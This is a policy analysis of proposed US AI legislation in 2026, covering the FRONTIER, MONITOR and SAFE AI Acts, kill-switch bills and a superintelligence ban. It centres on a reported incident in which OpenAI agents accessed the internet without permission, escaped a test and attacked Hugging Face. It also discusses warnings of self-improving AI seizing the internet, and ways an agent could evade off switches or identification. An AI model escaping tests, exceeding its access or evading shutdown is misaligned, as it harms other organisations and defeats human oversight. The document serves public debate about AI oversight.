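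Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) compares several ways of handling harm from autonomous AI and recommends studying how to combine them. That seems sensible, because each is inadequate for different kinds of harm. Lawsuits work for breaches that cost millions, where a victim can sue and the company can pay. Insurance can extend compensation to losses in the billions. For greater harm, the most relevant provision in these bills may be Murphy's threat of prison, since executives can't escape a sentence by putting their company into bankruptcy. A conviction would still require a prosecutor to prove what the executives knew and a working court to hear the case.

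## The FRONTIER Act and rival plans for a federal regulator

A lawsuit can't recover more than a company can afford to pay, so some members of Congress want a regulator that can act before damage happens. The plan that has drawn the most attention comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who later drafted the CLAIM Act. It began in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft and became the FRONTIER Act in July. In November Trahan rewrote its most disputed part, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

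### The June draft

Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws. Trahan agreed to work with him because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at hacking, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026). Obernolte accepted federal oversight of the biggest developers, and Trahan accepted limits on the states. They published the Great American AI Act on June 4.

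The heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These companies would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that they would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Trahan's office defended using private auditors in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), calling them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

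Bullock, who writes for the Institute for Law & AI, thought this draft was the best federal framework published so far. It would give CAISI $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules for auditors. Those rules matter because an auditor chosen and paid by the company it inspects has a reason to be lenient, and state governments are poorly equipped to prevent this. But while CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, a company that hired one and ignored its advice might face no penalty. The main safety provisions also included no power to stop a dangerous model.

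In return, states would have lost some power to regulate AI for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use one. Bullock expected courts to read the override broadly. He pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

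On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Conservatives objected too, including Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called preemption a "non-starter".

### What the export-control order changed

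Eight days after the draft came out, the Commerce Department's export-control order led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. Bullock objected to the method, because the government was apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for AI, and gave Anthropic no due process. He did not take a position on whether the danger justified the order.

The order weakened one of the main arguments against a federal law. Companies that opposed regulation could no longer assume that blocking a bill would prevent government intervention, because the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model off the market overnight. They now had a reason to want a statute that limited both the government and themselves.

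Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) reads like a response to this episode. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to give written reasons, hold a hearing if the company asked for one, and prove that the evidence supported the order. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

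These protections are weaker than they look. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which a company could challenge it in court only on constitutional grounds. In June, without any such procedure, the Commerce Department let companies use Mythos again within three weeks. The ban on other methods also covers only imminent catastrophic risks. If officials called a model a serious security risk but not a catastrophic one, they could argue that export controls were still available, and the government would then face fewer limits in responding to a smaller danger than to a larger one.

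The bill also leaves the final decision to the secretary of commerce, whose department issued the June order. Bullock describes the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, as generally skeptical of AI safety concerns, so the power might not be used when it is needed.

### From draft to bill

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with two other Republicans and two other Democrats, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI had admitted two days earlier that its agents were behind the Hugging Face breach. The breach probably does not explain the bill's tougher provisions, since the printed text is dated July 22 and the sponsors had been collecting comments on their draft for seven weeks. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes outside auditing of AI, had been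 worried about the June draft but endorsed the new bill. Purser's endorsement, one of several published by Capitol Releases, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing rules.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Three tiers, starting with anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations |
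| Outside audits | Licensed auditors for large developers | Yearly audits for large developers, plus continuing assessment by a licensed auditor for very large ones |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Power to halt a model | None among the main safety provisions | Commerce Secretary can halt a model for 45 days, then for renewable periods of 90 days |
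| Penalties | Fines for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records | Up to $1 million a day per violation; up to $10 million a day, and prison for willful violations, for defying a halt |
| State laws | Three-year override of laws on AI development | Permanent override of state duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk |

A "large" developer is one that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, which probably about five companies meet. The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded startup could no longer avoid every duty because it lacks revenue.

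A laboratory that raises $20 billion, sells nothing, and uses its models only to build better ones could still escape most of the Act's requirements. It would fall in the lowest tier because it has no revenue. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety plan or an auditor, and it would have to report on each model only when it made that model available to others. People worried about recursive self-improvement would most want to inspect this kind of company. Congress could close this gap by placing a developer in a higher tier if it meets either the revenue test or the spending test, instead of requiring both.

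The computing threshold has a similar flaw. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise it but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold, the law would not cover those models unless Congress changed it.

### What the auditors would check

The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own safety plan. The licensed auditors would also judge whether the plan was good enough. They would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would have to report at least every six months. Their work would cover models that a company used only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face agents were running on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

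They would apply an odd standard, under which a company passes if the expected benefits of its model outweigh the catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people, which is an average of 100 deaths. If the company can show that the model will probably speed up medical research enough to save 500 lives, it passes, even if a cheap safeguard would remove most of the danger. Judge Hand's formula for negligence compares the cost of a safeguard with the expected harm it would prevent. The FRONTIER Act's test doesn't include this comparison, so a company with a very useful model could leave a great deal of avoidable risk in place.

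The bill only partly addresses the gap Bullock found in the June draft. A company would have 14 days to tell its auditor how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the auditor would then have a week to give the company an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The company would have to include that opinion in a report to the Commerce Department. Regulations could set out when a company must take corrective action, but the bill itself does not clearly require companies to follow the auditor's recommendations. If the auditor thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

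The July text delays the safety plans and audits, but not the power to halt a model. If Congress had passed it in December 2026, companies would not have needed to publish their safety plans until December 2027. The licensed auditors would probably have started later still, because the government would first have had to write the rules, license an auditor, and then allow companies up to a year to hire one.

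### Would any of these powers have stopped OpenAI's agents?

The FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The bill counts "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even when nobody is hurt. It does not define the phrase, but the phrase seems clearly to cover agents that escape from a test and attack another company. OpenAI found evidence of its role on July 19, so the report would have been due on July 22, a day after the company told the public.

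The rule might have made more difference in May, when OpenAI's staff saw that an agent had accessed the internet without permission. The 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so failing to understand those facts would be a weak excuse. But a single agent's unauthorized connection might not count as a loss of control, and Congress could prevent a dispute by specifying in the bill whether it does.

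A halt is much less likely. The Secretary would need to find a present or impending risk that the model would contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm need not have happened yet. The breach also fits one of the required categories, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it injured nobody, and no known loss was close to $1 billion. The best argument for a halt would be that thousands of companies download files from Hugging Face, so agents that tampered with those files could have done enormous damage elsewhere. But the Secretary would need evidence that this was a real prospect, and the agents were looking for information about a scoring system.

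If the Secretary halted a model, the order would also cover later models trained in substantial part on that model's outputs, so a company could not get around the order by using the halted model to train a successor.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a stricter system in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), his MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model, which would in effect formalize what the Trump administration is already doing. A fixed approval process would be fairer to companies than a sudden export order, and it would find some dangers before they reached the public. But the approval requirement would not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI was not releasing anything. The bill would also let the government block dangerous models, and that power would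 have helped only if it applied to models still in testing and officials knew something was wrong.

Anthropic has written its own draft, AEGIS, which would allow a halt only above 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, about the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. The breach was far below that level. A company that sells AI models has an obvious interest in making them hard to shut down, but a high threshold can also be defended because a mistaken halt would cut off hospitals and security teams that rely on the model. If the final wording required the harm to have already happened, the power to halt a model would be nearly useless for preventing a first catastrophe.

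Senate Republican leader John Thune has been discussing a duty of care for AI developers, with court review, with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican. This approach suits the facts of the breach better than a standard based on the number of deaths. A judge could ask whether a careful company would have resumed its tests in July after what its staff saw in May. But unless a judge could also order a company to stop a dangerous test, the new duty would add little to ordinary negligence law.

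Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a regulatory framework. She argued in July that federal agencies should lead the testing of frontier models, whereas the FRONTIER Act would leave most testing to private auditors. Government testers might have noticed the agents' message board if they had been present during development, but not if they had seen only finished models. Hashim and colleagues count three serious frontier bills, which include neither Cantwell's framework nor the duty-of-care talks. The third is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

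The shutdown bill from Lieu and Moran was inspired by the breach but might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

The proposals mostly concern released models or enormous disasters, but the breach was a small disaster involving an unreleased model. Officials would have had more use for a modest power, such as suspending a particular test for a week or two after agents escape from it. A suspension would cost a company far less than losing a product, so Congress could reasonably set the threshold for using this power much lower than 50 deaths.

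### The dispute over state laws

Before 2026, supporters of preemption mostly tried to override state AI laws without putting much in their place. The Senate rejected this approach in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission later argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group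 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress clearly has the power to override state AI laws. The argument for using it is that a company selling the same model in 50 states should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, made this case at a debate on December 1. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages but limit the personal information they can keep to do so. He also said that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses.

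These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve them. It would leave states free to write their own laws protecting minors, including rules on age checks. Few small businesses train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends almost entirely on the group's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption adds to the economy. The estimate also predates the FRONTIER Act. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, whereas the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives only three examples of laws that the bill's preemption clause targets: the frontier safety laws of California, New York and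 Illinois. Preempting a few laws that apply to a few rich companies would save much less, if anything.

Bullock made a better argument for a federal law, which is that the federal government has far more money and expertise than any state and needs years of practice before it has to handle a serious AI emergency. This is a strong reason to create a federal regulator but a weaker reason to stop states from regulating. States have passed frontier safety laws while Congress has passed none, so a preemption clause could leave the rules of 2026 unchanged just as the models become more dangerous. For this reason, Bullock concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good, despite its admirable federal rules. He said it would be very reasonable for federal rules on audits, transparency and incidents to replace only state rules on the same subjects.

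The July bill came close to that trade, but its preemption clause has no expiry date. At the December debate, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, criticized the time limit in the June draft, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His complaint applies even more to a permanent rule.

The clause also covers more developers than the federal duties that are supposed to replace state law. The FRONTIER Act would impose duties only on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk duties on anyone who builds an AI model. If a company trained a dangerous biology model with a tenth of that computing power, it would have no duties under the federal law, and no state could make it publish a safety plan. The sponsors may not have intended this gap, and they could close it by limiting preemption to the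 companies that the federal rules cover.

### Trahan's revision

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a new version that replaces the ban on state rules with a federal minimum. States could keep or pass more protective laws, and the federal law would override only weaker ones. She had not released the full text by November 29. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill keeps the independent verification organizations and the power to block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards.

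A floor would be hard to apply when a state law is stricter than the federal rule in one respect and looser in another. For example, a state might require incident reports within 24 hours but only after someone has been injured, while the federal rule might allow 72 hours but also cover incidents in which nobody is hurt. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one requirement at a time. Comparing individual requirements would be better for safety, because companies would have to meet the stricter part of each law.

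A federal floor would deny the industry most of the benefit of preemption, because any state could still set stricter rules. Schruers wants "a harmonized national approach". EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress could achieve most of that by matching the strongest state protections, and that courts already set aside state laws that directly conflict with federal ones. Strong enough federal rules would give states less reason to add their own, but a single state could still break the uniformity by doing so.

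Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte. He has not publicly explained why he isn't on the new bill, but the change to preemption is the most likely reason. He supported the ten-year ban on state laws in 2025, and overriding those laws was what he got from the original deal.

The midterm elections changed what Trahan could ask for. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so from January a House bill will no longer need Republican votes. Lieu, who will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, has said he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules. Trahan may have made her bill easier to pass in the House but harder to pass elsewhere.

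### Who would control the regulator?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Critics of AI regulation often accuse the big developers of seeking this. The suspicion is natural when a company like Anthropic drafts its own law, and Hawley complained at the September hearing that AI executives wanted a role in writing the rules.

One version of the charge is that large companies want expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them. This objection is weak against the FRONTIER Act, whose most expensive duties fall only on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue. A startup wouldn't have to pay for a licensed auditor until its revenue passed that threshold. The objection is stronger against MONITOR, because a newcomer with an advanced model would have to wait for approval just as OpenAI would, with less money to cover its expenses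 in the meantime.

The greater danger is that the regulator and auditors would become too friendly with the companies. The FRONTIER Act has some sensible defenses against this. Auditors would have to disclose their funding and show they were independent of the industry. They could lose their licenses for approving a company that turned out to be unsafe, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether they were still independent.

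But the bill would protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Bullock had argued that under the Illinois law, only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit discouraged companies from hiring auditors who approve everything. The FRONTIER Act would largely remove that threat for auditors and rely on the government to revoke licenses instead. This might work under a vigilant regulator, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so an administration that wanted to go easy on AI companies could choose someone who agreed.

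Trahan's office answered a similar worry about the June draft by pointing out that state attorneys general could also enforce it, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure". The July bill still lets them enforce it, but if the US attorney general sues a company, they can't bring their own cases over the same violations, and any they have already filed must stop while the federal case goes on. A company could therefore be protected from a strong state lawsuit because the federal government had brought a weak one.

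Industry support alone doesn't prove that a bill is bad. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Trahan's office publicized praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organizations, and CCIA was not among them. A better sign of capture is a clause that helps the companies and no one else. The rule that the computing threshold can only go up is a good candidate.

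### Where the bills stand

The House has not voted on the FRONTIER Act. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Accounts of the bill from late November and early December mention neither, and Trahan was by then rewriting it. The less controversial parts of the June draft, on subjects such as research funding, advanced further. Saxena reports that in July the House Science Committee approved 11 bills carrying most of the package, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

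Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act about a month before pending bills expire, so he will almost certainly have to introduce it again. The Senate talks have not produced a bill to vote on.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to push for rules on frontier models but says the timing and scope of any law are uncertain. Democrats will still need at least four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. A bill with no Republican sponsor is unlikely to meet these requirements, so it matters whether Obernolte comes back.

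The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, although Congress has not yet decided what qualifications those auditors should have.

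## Warnings of self-improving AI and the bills to ban, halt or slow it

The FRONTIER Act would require audits of advanced models, and the MONITOR Act would require government approval before their release, but neither would limit how fast AI improves. Since July 2026, many people inside AI companies have warned that AI could take over AI research and then advance faster than anyone can control. Members of Congress have responded with proposals to ban superintelligence, require off switches, track AI agents and limit the growth of AI's abilities. None had become law by early December.

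### Who gave the warnings

In late July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing this research. The first 1,171 signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

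Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' open letter. The article's headline overstates what the signers wanted. The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they asked for preparations for a slowdown, so people could sign without agreeing on when one would be needed, or whether it ever would.

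Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that skeptics see such warnings as a way of making AI products seem all-powerful. Coxon left before any of his shares vested, so he had no stake in raising Anthropic's value.

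He had also worked there for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor. He feared that competition would eventually force it to. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct, but it is some evidence of what AI researchers believe. Evan Hubinger, a more senior colleague who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans, while stressing that current models pose little risk. News outlets disagreed about the odds he gave for the next decade. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* puts them above 10%, and KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'* puts them below 10%.

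On September 12, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He thought AI agents working together might seize the whole internet within a year, perhaps in as little as six months, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed with him the same day. All four had said similar things before. Altman had suggested in July that the industry might have to pace AI development, Gold reports. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Musk said in December 2025 that he would slow AI down if he could, and Hassabis in January and Amodei in February said they were willing to pause or slow down if others did too. Anthropic would still slow or pause its work only if its global competitors did the same and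 outsiders could verify it, the Los Angeles Times reports. That condition has not been met, so Anthropic has not had to slow down.

Later that month Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published a white paper with other researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) summarizes it. In one scenario, self-improving AI systems make a year's worth of progress in weeks. The researchers call this far from certain, but they want governments to have more information about automated research, and a way to pause it, before it starts.

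### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI research, where "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

But AI can lead a quarter of the work without making research anywhere near four times faster. If a project takes 100 days, and AI does 26 days' worth of it instantly while the rest takes as long as before, the project still takes 74 days, which is only about 1.35 times faster. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with the tasks that people lead, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. Anthropic also chose the definition and did the counting.

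METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, provided an outside check in November using Anthropic's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is the best public evidence that the weak form of recursive self-improvement is having a large effect. But it covers only one company and tasks with clear goals, which are easier for AI than deciding what to research. Readers also can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

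Neither figure shows that progress will run away. That depends on how much each generation of AI shortens the work on the next. Suppose the first generation takes 12 months to build. If each one then takes half as long as the one before, the next three take 6 months, 3 months and 6 weeks, and any number of generations would fit into two years. If each takes only 10% less time than the last, the fifth still takes almost 8 months. If the problems get harder as fast as the AI gets better, every generation takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. METR measured only one speed-up, which isn't enough to tell which case applies.

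Hinton and his coauthors list several things that could slow the process, including limited computing power and training runs that take a long time regardless of the researchers' skill. They also estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. But these AI researchers would share the same chips, and many would be waiting to run experiments.

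The companies' plans are more worrying than their figures. The Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI has built what the company calls an automated research intern and wants an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI admits it hasn't worked out how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the process by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027. Companies often miss their target dates, and Musk misses his more often than most. But even legislators who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion can be concerned when a company says it is working toward something it doesn't know how to make safe.

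### The political replies

President Trump responded on September 14 by calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* But Amodei and his rivals wanted everyone to slow down together, and a company doesn't lose customers to competitors that slow down too. Hawley also distrusts the executives' motives, but he concludes that it should be easier to sue their companies.

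House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. In the Senate, John Thune was already working on guardrails with Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, reviving a bill he and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. Cruz had read all of Coxon's posts and called them "highly concerning". He recalled asking Musk on his podcast how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and Musk answering 10% to 20%. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI, while Ro Khanna wanted an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and airplanes. Sanders invited lawmakers to a private briefing with AI researchers.

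Few members of Congress expected the warnings or the bills to produce a law. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Rick Scott, who listed Congress's unfinished business and asked, "So you think we’re going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." That may well be how Congress works, but if Hinton and his coauthors are right about AI, there will be little time to legislate after such a moment.

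Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed an accord with the heads of the leading AI companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Tam's *United States* calls the accord the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits, and leaves room for later regulation. Trump called the pledge "morally binding", meaning that courts cannot enforce it.

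Companies have made voluntary promises like this before. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Meta and OpenAI promising in 2025 to stop development if a system became too dangerous, and Anthropic making a similar commitment in 2023. Sanders says none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. The companies could reply that none of their systems has reached that point, but each company decides for itself whether one has. An outside auditor could help, provided the company can't overrule the auditor.

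### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the House letter to OpenAI, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. Sanders and Casar had not formally introduced the bill by mid-September, but their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes what it would do.

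The bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Its summary defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

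The first definition is much too broad. Superintelligence usually means AI that is better than the best humans at nearly everything, whereas this definition requires only that AI match unspecified humans at many things. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill might make Astra illegal. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, so OpenAI could have to delete a product that people were using for ordinary office work. The sponsors could avoid this by covering only systems that outperform leading experts at nearly all cognitive work.

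The second definition is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test it directly. Officials would have to look for the separate abilities an AI would need, such as hacking, deceiving people and resisting shutdown. According to the summary, the agency would do this kind of work, monitoring frontier systems at every stage and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. That may be the most practical part of the plan, because an official can test whether a model obeys a shutdown command without first defining superintelligence.

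Anyone who violated the ban or tried to could face up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means that the government would dissolve it. But researchers often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so a prosecutor would find it hard to show that researchers who expected another modest improvement had attempted to build superintelligence.

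The bill's temporary pause would probably matter more in practice than its permanent ban, because a company can tell whether it is doing advanced AI development much more easily than whether it is about to create superintelligence. The pause would stop advanced development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. Its length would depend on the president, who could end it early by quickly setting up an agency with weak rules or prolong it by taking years to set one up.

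Sanders had already tried to slow AI in March, when he introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. The halt would be simple to enforce because inspectors can easily find a half-built data center. But existing data centers would keep running, and self-improving AI might improve largely by finding better ways to use the chips it already has.

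### Off switches and name tags for agents

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. It would require companies developing advanced AI to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users. In September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced a Senate measure that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. After Coxon resigned, Lieu called Coxon's posts "exhibit number 739" for passing the House bill.

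Requirements for off switches may have the best chance of becoming law, because almost nobody objects to them. Trump has said he favors them, and a company can install one without changing how it does research. But an off switch helps only if someone knows to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in July, but did not realize until days after the attack that they were responsible. Lieu and Moran's bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, which is when the breach took place. If a model copied itself onto computers outside the company, the switch might not stop the copies.

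Recursive self-improvement also makes an AI harder to turn off. If the AI writes most of a company's code and runs most of its experiments, turning it off stops the company's own work, so managers will be slow to do it on ambiguous evidence. Congress could require regular shutdown drills, in which a company turns off its research agents for a day and shows that its staff can carry on. Drills would be annoying, but they would show whether the off switch works and how much the company depends on its AI.

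The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with finding agents. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced it on September 9, citing the Hugging Face breach. Under the bill, the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write guidelines on how organizations should track agents, verify who built them, monitor their actions and decide whether those actions are acceptable.

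Agent identification would do little to slow AI, but it could help with a problem that affects all the liability bills, since victims often can't tell whose agent attacked them. If reputable agents carried reliable identification, a website could refuse agents without it. An agent that breaks out of a test would probably not identify itself honestly, so the benefit would come mainly from excluding unidentified agents.

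A fourth proposal directly targets automated AI research. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. CAISI, part of NIST, would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. Its evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Government evaluations of a model before deployment would also have to test its ability to do AI research.

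Harrigan's office stressed that companies would take part voluntarily, so a developer with alarming figures could decline. The bill is still worth passing because the main public figures on the trend Congress is debating come from companies that define them as they like. If CAISI published a standard definition, people could at least compare companies, and a developer that refused to report would attract attention.

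### The SAFE AI Act

The most ambitious bipartisan proposal is the SAFE AI Act, from Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill as a floor that would let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy evidently supports its very strong powers over AI on ordinary grounds, since her quoted remarks are about clear rules and an outside check on companies' work and don't mention superintelligence or extinction.

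Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. This testing might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test. But on-site evaluators might have understood what OpenAI's staff saw in May, when an agent reached the internet without permission.

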